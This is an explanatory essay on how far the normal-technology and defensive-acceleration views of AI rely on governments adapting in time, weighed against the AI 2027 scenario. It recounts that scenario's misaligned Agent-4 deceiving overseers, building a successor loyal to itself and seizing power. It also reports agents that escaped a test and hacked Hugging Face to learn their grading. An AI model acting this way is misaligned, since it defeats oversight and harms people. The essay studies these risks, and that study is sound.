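# How much government adaptation the normal-technology and defensive-acceleration views of AI assume

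## The takeover scenario, the two replies, and what they ask of governments

Societies adapt to a new technology by changing their laws, habits and organisations so that it does less harm. In Britain, for example, speed limits and road-safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths without removing cars. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues apply this idea to AI in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread, and contrast it with measures that change what developers build or who can access it.

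Two views of AI depend heavily on adaptation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see "AI as normal technology", and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for "defensive acceleration". Both are opposed to a widely read forecast from 2025 in which adaptation fails and AI kills nearly everyone.

### The scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells its story month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains AI systems chiefly to speed up AI research. By March 2027 its systems write code better than any human. By September a system called Agent-4 beats every human at AI research, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that training has given it aims its makers did not intend. Staff find signs of this and a memo leaks,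 but a committee of company managers and government officials votes six to four to keep using the system, with a Chinese rival two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor to serve Agent-4. By the end of 2027 that successor is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best human at every mental task, and senior officials come to rely on its advice. It makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and a joint system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 covers much of the planet with robot factories and in mid-2030 kills almost all humans with biological weapons. In a second ending, the company slows down and people stay in control.

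The writers meant this as a forecast and tested it in about 25 tabletop exercises, but they did not think it more likely than not. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that a detailed hypothesis can be worth having even when it is unlikely. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match top humans at virtually everything, but their median dates were later. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively. In a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk (2025), they gave 2030, 2035 and 2033. For a government that has to prepare, the difference between 2027 and 2033 is at least one full term of office.

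### Two replies

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), appeared two weeks after the scenario by coincidence, and they compared the two afterwards, so it is not strictly a reply. They argue that AI's effects will come slowly, because AI does good or harm when people put it to use, and use spreads over decades because people and organisations are slow to change. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean small. They intend the argument to hold even if AI speeds up AI research. Given decades to adapt, they would leave most dangers to the bodies that already regulate each field, and would prepare for catastrophe by making society harder to damage. In the Asterisk statement they accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if AI that matches top humans arrives and enters use within the decade.

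In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's speed for the sake of argument, though he expects slower progress. He objects that only one side in the story gets stronger. The leading AI acquires enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though the world has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the leading AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, its closest rival could be fitting buildings with air filters, lamps and sensors. Humans might not win cleanly, but a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it. He also says a slower arrival of AI would be safer, and leans towards a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

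The two replies therefore depend on different facts. If AI spreads quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor's main premise fails, while Buterin's fails only if defenders don't keep up. All three would rather have capable AI widely held in a resilient society than closely guarded by a few people.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

Adoption is one person's or organisation's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the spread of its use through society. A dentist who buys software to write up appointments has adopted it, and the software has diffused once most dentists use it and have rearranged their staff and records around it. The pacing problem is that law and regulation tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern. For example, small drones were already flying over the United States when the aviation authority set out clear rules for them in 2016.

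A sector regulator is a public body that oversees one field, whatever technology people use in it. A medicines agency, for example, checks that a drug is safe and works, regardless of whether a chemist or a computer found the molecule. How well a regulator performs depends on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. State capacity requires staff, money, legal powers, information and coordination. A country with a strict law on restaurant kitchens but no inspectors lacks the capacity to enforce it. Foresight means acting on a harm before it happens because there is good reason to expect it, as when a town raises its river wall because rainfall records show a risk of flooding.

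Resilience is a system's capacity to absorb harm, recover and keep working. A resilience policy builds that capacity before the harm comes. For example, an air filter in a school removes some of any virus from the air, including one that no laboratory has yet identified. Bernardi and colleagues use the word slightly differently, to mean a society's capacity to adapt, but a government would do much the same things to build either.

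Nonproliferation is policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. The usual instrument is an export licence, which a chipmaker has to apply for before it ships certain processors abroad. Another would be a ban on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix their behaviour) are public. Anyone with the hardware can run and modify such a model, and its developer cannot recall it once it is released.

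Whether wide access is wise depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more in a given field. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the attackers who exploit them and the firms that fix them, and the balance may differ for biological viruses. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is Buterin's programme of speeding up technologies that favour defence and spread power rather than concentrate it. Better locks on every front door would fit the programme, but a camera in every street would not if one control room ran them all, even if the cameras prevented as many burglaries, because that would concentrate power. Buterin calls his approach "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down all the wolves.

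### Five things a government must do

The claim that institutions will adapt is hard to check. Bernardi and colleagues break adaptation into a cycle with three parts: assessing the risks, choosing among possible responses, and putting the choice into effect and measuring whether it works. The last part is too broad for judging governments, because a measure can fail for lack of a law, money, or staff. Using five steps makes it easier to see where things go wrong. A city with lead in its drinking water can serve as an example.

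1. Notice the change. The city tests its taps and finds the lead.
2. Decide what to do. The council weighs new pipes against household filters, and picks.
3. Obtain legal power and money. It needs a budget, and the right to dig on private land.
4. Carry the measure out. Crews replace the pipes street by street.
5. Correct it. The city tests the taps again and changes the plan if the lead is still there.

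Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking came decades after its harms were widely understood. They expect AI to be harder to deal with, because it moves faster and because AI systems often cause harm indirectly. If some of the damage is irreversible, a late response may not help.

*AI 2027* describes a fictional government, which proves nothing about real ones but shows what a failure at each step might look like. The government learns of a dangerous model fairly early, when OpenBrain briefs officials in February 2027, eight months before the fatal vote. The company does this only because it wants to stay on good terms with the one body that could stop it. It doesn't tell Britain's testing institute, because it had agreed to share models before deployment and counts only public release as deployment.

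The government handles the decision less well. The President sees a memo with options from business as usual to nationalisation and listens to advisers from the technology industry. He adds some security terms to a defence contract, but Chinese spies still steal the model.

The government exercises its legal power mostly through that contract. It draws up plans to use emergency production law, but to give OpenBrain its competitors' computers rather than to restrain it. Execution is respectable, with staff getting their security clearances within two months, though one spy stays in place. Correction fails completely. After the vote, the company applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, and the oversight committee is soon judging the new system on evidence the system itself has arranged.

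Most of the damage in this story happens after officials know they have a problem. More information would have helped them, but they also needed the power to stop the company and the will to use it.

### Better, or earlier, than before?

Do the two replies depend on governments carrying out these five steps better or earlier than they have in the past, and do Narayanan, Kapoor and Buterin say so?

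Both replies need some measures to start early. Filters that arrive after an epidemic do little for people who have already caught the disease. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise describe resilience as action taken before harm occurs, so that a government is better able to limit the damage. This requires some foresight, which is in some tension with their scepticism about prediction. In a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that AI's social effects even three to five years ahead are anyone's guess. They therefore favour measures that would help whatever AI turns out to do, such as early-warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and more technical expertise in government. A finance ministry can pay for these without forecasting a particular disaster, but it still has to spend the money before any harm has occurred.

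Narayanan and Kapoor open their essay with the claim that keeping control of AI needs no drastic policy interventions, but they also concede that regulators have been slow to act on social media, and that AI adoption could in principle run so fast that regulators step in too late. When they wrote the essay, they had seen no such rush in high-stakes uses. They go further in the guide, where they write that policymakers will have to "react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts" and that the reform of sclerotic institutions is uncertain. Their example is American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology at enormous cost. They expect even the policies that every camp supports to be a huge challenge in practice.

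By comparison, Narayanan's verdict in his conference slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, looks generous. He writes that there is work to do to prepare for catastrophic risks "but we're on track". This is a line on a slide rather than an argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the air traffic control example unless the work is easier than modernising a radar system or there is a very long time to do it. The normal-technology view is that there will be a long time, and most of its confidence in governments seems to come from that assumption.

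The scenario team agrees with part of this programme. In the Asterisk statement, both teams say that governments must build the capacity to track AI and can help coordinate defences that have to come from someone other than the AI companies. This covers noticing and some of carrying out, but leaves open who would pay and under what law.

Buterin asks for much more in much less time. He would divide the work among national governments, local authorities responsible for security, and individuals with open-source tools. He admits that many of his countermeasures look "unrealistic to deploy into the real world on a short timeline". He replies that the scenario is set in a world where machines can rebuild the landscape in a few years, whereas today people are slow and much of government still runs on pen and paper. This is a fair answer about the fourth step, because robots that can build the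 factories can presumably install the filters too.

It helps much less with the second and third steps. Faster machines do not obviously shorten a city council's argument over who pays for the sensors, or a court case over who may read them. Buterin sees at least one version of the problem. He writes that governments could "get lazy" and all come to depend on Palantir, the American data-analysis company, whereas his plan needs defences that no single system controls. His only suggestion for preventing this is that "we need to just make the right choice".

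## Why slow adoption is said to give sector regulators time

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades and regulators to use that time. They make the case most fully in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They divide technical change into four stages and look for what limits the speed of each one.

Invention is the discovery of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a code editor with a built-in language model. Adoption and diffusion follow. Since most of AI's benefits and harms arise in those last two stages, a laboratory breakthrough doesn't by itself mean that regulators have fallen behind.

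### Four speed limits

The case for slow invention is the weakest of the four. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, and that for decades this led them to neglect neural networks, the basis of today's AI. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied more than a billion citations and found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more papers. But they don't rely on this evidence, because they intend their argument to hold however fast methods improve.

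Innovation is slow because a method that works in a test may not work dependably in the world. AlphaZero took a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but took over two decades because safety required each round of driving to be only somewhat larger than the last. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, reported a similar gap between accuracy and reliability in AI agents. An agent that scores 70% may succeed every time on seven tasks out of ten, so a firm can hand it those seven. Or it may fail at any task three times in ten, so someone has to check everything. His team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

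Adoption takes time because people have to learn what a product is good for and change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In their 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users tried them on any given day. These figures from 2024 and 2025 don't show how fast use will grow.

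The main example of slow diffusion is electricity. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little at first. The economic historian Paul David showed that the productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central generating station. By then owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines, given workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained.

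Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most damage. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which child is in danger. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. To explain the caution, they describe a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew.

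The tool's poor performance is a good reason for hospitals to adopt such tools slowly, but it doesn't show that they do. Many hospitals had adopted this one before outsiders showed how badly it worked. The 2021 evaluation by Andrew Wong and colleagues, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, calls it "widely implemented" in its title.

### Who pays for accidents

Even with plenty of time, regulators might fail if firms that cut corners on safety drive out firms that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that industries have competed this way before and that governments know how to stop it. American steamboat companies competed by cutting corners on safety in the nineteenth century, and so did mines, meatpackers, garment factories and the early aviation industry.

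In their view, these races happened because companies could push the cost of poor safety onto other people. Suppose a firm can save $1 million by skipping a precaution, and the resulting accidents cost the firm $200,000 and everyone else $5 million. The firm profits by skipping it, and a more careful rival loses business. If a court makes the firm pay for all the damage, skipping the precaution loses money and the race stops. Inspections and compulsory standards can also stop the race. So can safety labels, since customers often can't judge safety for themselves.

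The details differ from one industry to the next, so Narayanan and Kapoor would leave them to sector regulators. They note that most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply whether or not a firm uses AI. Making firms pay for accidents has a limit, they say, because a company could be so large that it takes "civilization with it" when it fails, and the prospect of bankruptcy would then protect nobody. They regard such concentrated power as a bigger problem than the accident.

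Regulators can end a race to the bottom on safety, but judging by past industries, it may take them a couple of generations. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, and gives meatpacking and coal mining as examples. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own dates, the race in mining lasted through the nineteenth century and into the twentieth.

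Self-driving cars are the main modern success on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. Of the four large companies they compare, Waymo had the best safety record and reportedly a strong safety culture. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence, and by the time of the essay its owner was about to close it. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulators' scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety caused much of the difference in the companies' commercial success, and that regulators played a "small but helpful" part. Federal, state and local bodies set standards and gathered evidence, and companies knew they could lose their licences.

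Four companies are a small sample, and a company with better engineers would probably have fewer crashes and more customers whatever regulators did. Cruise is the most convincing case, because the authorities took away something the company couldn't do without. In aviation, the other success, regulators held AI to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to speed up adoption, and could penalise companies that fell short.

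Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently. The algorithms that choose what appears in people's feeds are a kind of AI, and TikTok's rise pushed its competitors to rely on them more heavily. Critics blame these algorithms for many social ills, market forces didn't solve the problem, and regulators were slow. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest two reasons. First, when a fault causes a car crash, investigators can usually find it, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. It is very hard to show that a feed caused a teenager's depression, and researchers still disagree about such effects. Second, transport regulators had more than a century to develop standards. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

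Neither reason has much to do with the speed of adoption. Regulators had well over a decade with social media, and more time wouldn't obviously have helped while nobody could agree on what the harm was. Slow adoption seems most useful where people can see the harm and know whom to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some future uses of AI will resemble transport and others will resemble social media, and they recommend gathering evidence early and requiring companies to be open about what they do. That seems sensible, but it requires governments to spend money and political effort looking for harms not yet proved.

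### Regulators as a cause of the delay

Regulation causes some of the slow adoption that benefits regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it often limits how quickly AI is adopted for high-stakes uses, citing American supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, they add that malpractice liability and professional codes also discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot. About 12% of American doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

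Regulation restricts adoption even more in the legal profession. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes American laws that forbid anyone but a licensed lawyer to apply legal knowledge to a particular person's circumstances. More than 70% of people sued by debt collectors lose by default because they never respond, although responding isn't complicated. Upsolve, a nonprofit, began training volunteers to help people fill in New York's response form, and asked a court to protect it from these laws. A judge agreed, but an appeals court threw out the ruling. An AI tool could give the same help, but the organisation behind it might face fines or criminal liability. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal paperwork, has faced lawsuits over such laws since 2011.

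The prediction that AI will spread slowly therefore depends partly on governments continuing to slow it down. If hospitals adopt AI slowly because a regulator requires evidence first, the regulator can't count on the same delay after it drops that requirement.

Some of the delay has causes other than rules, however. In David's account, the benefits of electric motors took 40 years to arrive because factories had to be redesigned around them. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation. So loosening the rules would shorten the delay without ending it, and the effect would probably vary a great deal between, say, law and farming.

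Narayanan and Kapoor want some of the rules that limit AI use loosened. Narayanan said in the Seoul keynote that regulation often flatly prohibits productive uses of AI, often for good reasons, but that the rules "will need to be modified" to allow adoption. In law, Curl and colleagues discuss reforms including regulatory sandboxes, where firms can try a new service under supervision with some of the usual rules suspended.

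Suppose a diagnostic tool needs three years to win approval, and hospitals then need five years to reorganise around it. If the government abolishes approval, the tool reaches general use in five years instead of eight. The regulator loses those three years, along with its means of finding out what the tool does and its chance to refuse it. It now learns of faults from injured patients, so oversight after release matters more, but it has less time to respond before hospitals depend on the tool.

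A sandbox would do less damage than this, because the regulator keeps watching. Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation versus diffusion a "false tradeoff", and some of their examples are persuasive. A rule that labels all of insurance "high-risk" may cover software that reads scanned forms as well as software that decides claims. Exempting the form reader would weaken oversight almost not at all. Regulation can also speed up adoption, as when a US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures valid and helped people trust online transactions. But someone in government has to make these distinctions product by product and resist pressure to exempt both kinds of software. That takes expert staff and is harder than either keeping the old rule or scrapping it.

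Law also gives some indication of what might happen once the rules are looser. AI makes it easier to file lawsuits, and Curl and colleagues expect that if this produces a flood of legal work, judges will take longer over cases or leave more of the work to assistants. AI can overwhelm a court in this way even if the court doesn't use it, and the same could happen to a regulator that has to read a growing number of applications and complaints.

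### What the argument leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor caution that a sudden rush to adopt AI could leave regulators too little time to respond, so they call the adoption rate of new AI applications a key metric to track. They also say that the slow pace of regulation is a problem even if adoption never speeds up, which is one reason they favour resilience. Sometimes rules come only after the damage, as with the limits on automated trading that followed the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010.

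*AI as Normal Technology* excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis than the essay could give. For civilian AI, the essay sees little reason for countries to race each other to the bottom on safety, since a badly regulated product mostly causes accidents in the country that allowed it. It compares this to nuclear power, which had no arms race and met a strong public backlash in many countries. It accepts that military AI may be closer to nuclear weapons, which did have an arms race. The exclusion leaves a large gap in a comparison with *AI 2027*, in which competition with China is a main reason for keeping the misaligned system running. An army also has no outside regulator that can refuse to approve its software, as a medicines agency can refuse to approve a company's drug.

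Misuse is another exception. Thompson had accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary government action. In May 2026 they replied in a second essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that slow diffusion is their argument about the labour market. Their argument about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to retrain staff or worry about losing a licence. The diffusion argument still applies to accidents, since a faulty diagnostic tool can't hurt patients until a hospital uses it.

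This was more a clarification than a retreat, since they had already said in the 2025 guide that their economic and safety arguments were largely separate. But they also summed up their thesis there by saying that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, which gives people many chances to intervene and less reason to worry about how fast capabilities develop. A reader could easily take that to cover every kind of risk. With misuse, deployment may be just one person running a downloaded model, which leaves far fewer chances to intervene.

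Regulators have much less time to prepare for attacks that use AI than for changes to jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor speak of decades for jobs, but in the Knight Institute essay they estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the most advanced. They recall that when malicious software first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth either, and say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. A regulator that takes two years to write a rule could be in time for software that changes how dentists work but far too late for software that helps someone steal their patients' records.

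### If strong AGI arrives within a decade

Whether regulators get this time also depends on how capable AI becomes. In their joint statement, published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the scenario team define strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as something like "humans in the cloud". They mean AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology before that point, but that it will not remain one if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade.

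When a machine takes over a task today, the people who did it can usually move to another, and the tasks that machines can't do hold back the rest. Strong AGI would also be better than people at moving to the new task. This would weaken several of the speed limits at once. A system that adapts like a top engineer and learns a job like a good recruit wouldn't need years of separate product development for every trade, and its employer wouldn't have to learn much to use it. Regulators would have to work much faster or deliberately slow adoption.

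The two teams disagree about how likely strong AGI is to arrive soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think that companies can't build it in the laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, and that this would limit the pace of development. They think their framework might still be useful if strong AGI came gradually, but they consider it too distant to plan for. The scenario team thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within a decade, and that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before then. Both teams thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, so in November 2025 they agreed that regulators probably had at least a little over three years.

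Narayanan still attached a similar condition in July 2026, when he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself. He doesn't think self-improvement would be enough on its own, because many of the bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. One of his examples is new medical treatments, which often need clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. Some of that time is needed because diseases can progress slowly, and more capable AI can't speed them up. The rest of the delay will last only as long as medicines regulators keep requiring the trials.

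## Why resilience is preferred to restricting access

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience to deal with unforeseen catastrophes and with misuse, which slow adoption does little to prevent. They reject the obvious alternative, nonproliferation, partly because they doubt it would work and partly because of the powers a government would need to enforce it.

### Four ways to govern a new technology

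In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a scheme from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, whose *Resilience* (2017) describes four approaches to governing a new technology. Regulators use risk analysis and precaution before any harm occurs, while liability and resilience deal with harm that has already happened.

Risk analysis means estimating how much harm a product will do and then reducing it to an acceptable level. It suits a new chemical, because laboratories can test the chemical on animals and compare it with similar ones. Precaution means holding a technology back until someone shows it is safe. Marchant and Stevens would apply precaution to experiments that make flu viruses more contagious, since an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. Liability means that whoever causes harm pays for it, as after a crash involving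 a self-driving car. A software company practises resilience when it releases an early version with known bugs, asks users what went wrong, and fixes the problems.

AI is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a technology to manage through resilience. Risk analysis needs good data, and even for well-studied poisons the results can depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Estimates of the danger from dioxins and furans, two groups of toxic chemicals, have differed 1,600-fold on the same experimental evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think the problem is much worse for AI, because its risks are so hard to identify before people use it. Insurers can price car insurance using records of past accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates of their likelihood often differ by orders of magnitude.

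Marchant and Stevens object to precaution mainly because it usually ignores what people lose by going without the technology. Its supporters have also mostly avoided saying how much uncertainty should trigger it, or what evidence would be enough to lift it. Narayanan and Kapoor add a political objection. They think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they include many beliefs about superintelligence among these.

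Liability works better but often fails for lack of proof. Marchant and Stevens imagine someone whose lungs are damaged by carbon nanotubes, tiny fibres that many companies put in their products. The victim would have to show which company's fibres caused the damage, perhaps decades later, when the company may no longer exist.

This scheme doesn't settle whether resilience is the right approach to AI. Marchant and Stevens chose it for AI because they considered the risk of superintelligence "diffuse and distant", a judgement that was easier to make in 2017. They also say the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible, so someone who expects an AI takeover within ten years could accept the rest of their article and still treat AI like the flu virus.

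Narayanan and Kapoor also define resilience more broadly than Marchant and Stevens do. For Marchant and Stevens, resilience limits the damage after something has gone wrong, and most of the expense comes only then. Narayanan and Kapoor include making harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model. This makes sense, but it means much of the expense comes earlier. A hospital, for example, has to fix its software before the thief uses the model to attack it.

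### What governments would do

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups:

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the capacity to respond, for example by funding research on AI risks and requiring developers of high-stakes systems to be open about them.
3. Putting defences in place that would help whatever AI becomes. These include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for software developers to find flaws with AI.
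4. Spreading AI and authority over it, by promoting competition, releasing open models, making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators instead of one.

They hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on the first three groups. They admit that spreading AI and authority over it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would still do so cautiously, but they also want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

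Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so changing course would be difficult. Such releases also seem to fail Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, that a good policy should do no harm if its main assumptions prove wrong. They would answer that restricting AI fails the same test, because concentrating AI in a few hands makes terrorism, inequality and threats to democracy harder to defend against. They doubt that a compromise would work. A government therefore has to choose partly on how likely it thinks superintelligence is, although Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can meaningfully estimate such probabilities.

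Marchant and Stevens offer more detailed tools, many of which would help regulators correct their mistakes. A law can require an agency to review a rule every few years, or make the rule expire unless the agency renews it. In 1990, California required that 2% of each large carmaker's sales be zero-emission vehicles by 1998, rising to 10% by 2003. The state reviewed the programme every two years and eventually relaxed it. Regulators can also monitor products after sale and recall the dangerous ones. Without such powers, they may be too strict at the start. For example, the US Department of Agriculture loses its authority over a genetically modified crop after approving it, which probably makes the department too cautious beforehand.

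Other tools, such as medicine stockpiles and money that companies must set aside for accidents, prepare for the damage itself. These can be politically awkward. The Japanese nuclear industry apparently had no robots ready to enter highly radioactive areas when the Fukushima plant failed, because owning them would have suggested to the public that an accident was possible.

American law makes this kind of regulation difficult. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, agencies must consult the public and prepare for court challenges before they finalize a rule. Many major rules take six to eight years, and revising one requires a similarly long procedure. Courts often strike down agencies' attempts to adjust as they learn. *Advancing Resilience through Law* (2018) describes a similar problem in most countries and adds that governments had generally not adopted the proposed reforms. Legal scholars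 who recommend resilience therefore also warn that governments are badly set up for it.

### Defences beyond the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse "downstream" of the AI model, where an attacker tries to use what it produces. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords. A criminal might scan social media for employees who have posted personal details, have a model write each of them a persuasive email, and then use the stolen passwords to break into the company.

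A model asked for one persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the rest of a criminal's plan exists only in the criminal's own software. Training the model to refuse such requests would also block honest marketers, but without that training it would write the criminal's email. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such training deters casual attackers, but they think email filters, browsers that block fake websites, secure operating systems and staff training work better. Companies developed these defences over decades against human fraudsters and can strengthen them against AI.

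They make the same argument about biological weapons. Someone with instructions for making one still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can track dangerous materials and have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would also stop a terrorist who found the instructions in a library.

Events in the summer of 2026 exposed a gap in this plan. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models in that summer's incidents had not been released to the public, and conclude that the law must also cover how companies develop and test AI.

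The 2025 essay also placed the main defence against misaligned AI downstream. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to invest in "AI control", meaning security measures that limit what an agent can do. This wouldn't restrict who may have AI, but it would put an important defence inside the AI company. Better security at Hugging Face might also have helped, so the incident is a reason to have defences both inside AI companies and downstream.

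### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments couldn't keep powerful AI scarce for long. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and a government or rich company can easily afford to train a leading model. As methods improve and hardware gets cheaper, more people can afford it, so the restrictions have to cover more people. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, and inspecting data centres becomes less practical as training needs fewer computers.

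In their May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, they compare restricting access to AI with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, which took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI. The obvious candidate is advanced chips, and they regard export controls on them as a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree. But they don't expect such controls to keep dangerous capabilities scarce while open-weight models and paid online access leave the public only months behind the best laboratories.

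They also object that nonproliferation fails all at once. Suppose a government allows only five companies to build powerful models, and someone steals one and publishes it. Any criminal can then use it, and hospitals that had counted on the restriction have no other protection. By comparison, if one company's email filter fails, other companies still have theirs. A cheaper way to train models could have the same effect as a theft. Having few suppliers is also a weakness, because a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. In the 2000s, attackers exploited this kind of uniformity with worms, programs that spread by themselves between Windows computers.

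The companies that kept their licences would face less competition, and only their researchers would have the access that some safety research needs. The government would gain lasting power over what people may build and publish. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released such software. Court rulings and government decisions later undid these restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible. They also mention an opposite case, in which Americans accepted more surveillance by the FBI after terrorists took up dynamite.

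Most of these arguments are stronger against permanent restrictions than against short delays. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A delay of a few months could help a power company a lot if it uses the time to fix its software, but otherwise it only postpones the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor are less clear about how much government capacity a licensing system would itself require.

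### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In his May 2026 essay, Thompson calls *AI as Normal Technology* one of the wisest things he has read about AI, but asks whether it might be wrong. He accepts that new technologies normally bring an arms race between attack and defence, as with locks and lockpicks, that settles down without destroying the world. But he worries that AI may learn to improve itself, whereas cars, which also changed the world, "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI learning to improve itself by 2028 at 60%.

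According to the Knight Institute reply, Thompson also argues that AI is abnormal because its dangers can emerge without even its developers knowing. He thinks this would justify "extraordinary" rules against selling products that are too dangerous. He may have been thinking of Anthropic's decision not to release its Claude Mythos model to the broader public because it was so good at hacking, which he had written about in April (Thompson 2026).

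Uncertainty about what a model can do is a serious argument for delaying its release, because a government can hold the model back while people find out. A hospital can't prepare as easily for an unknown attack, though backups of its records would help against many kinds.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Thompson never says exactly what the government should do, so they set out what they would count as extraordinary. They give three marks, and a measure becomes more extraordinary the more of them it has:

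- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that someone expects but nobody has demonstrated.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

A licensing law that Congress passed in the usual way would have only the first two marks. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out such measures but want a stronger justification. They also say that a precautionary measure is more extraordinary when a less restrictive alternative, such as resilience, is viable. Their case therefore depends heavily on whether governments can make society resilient.

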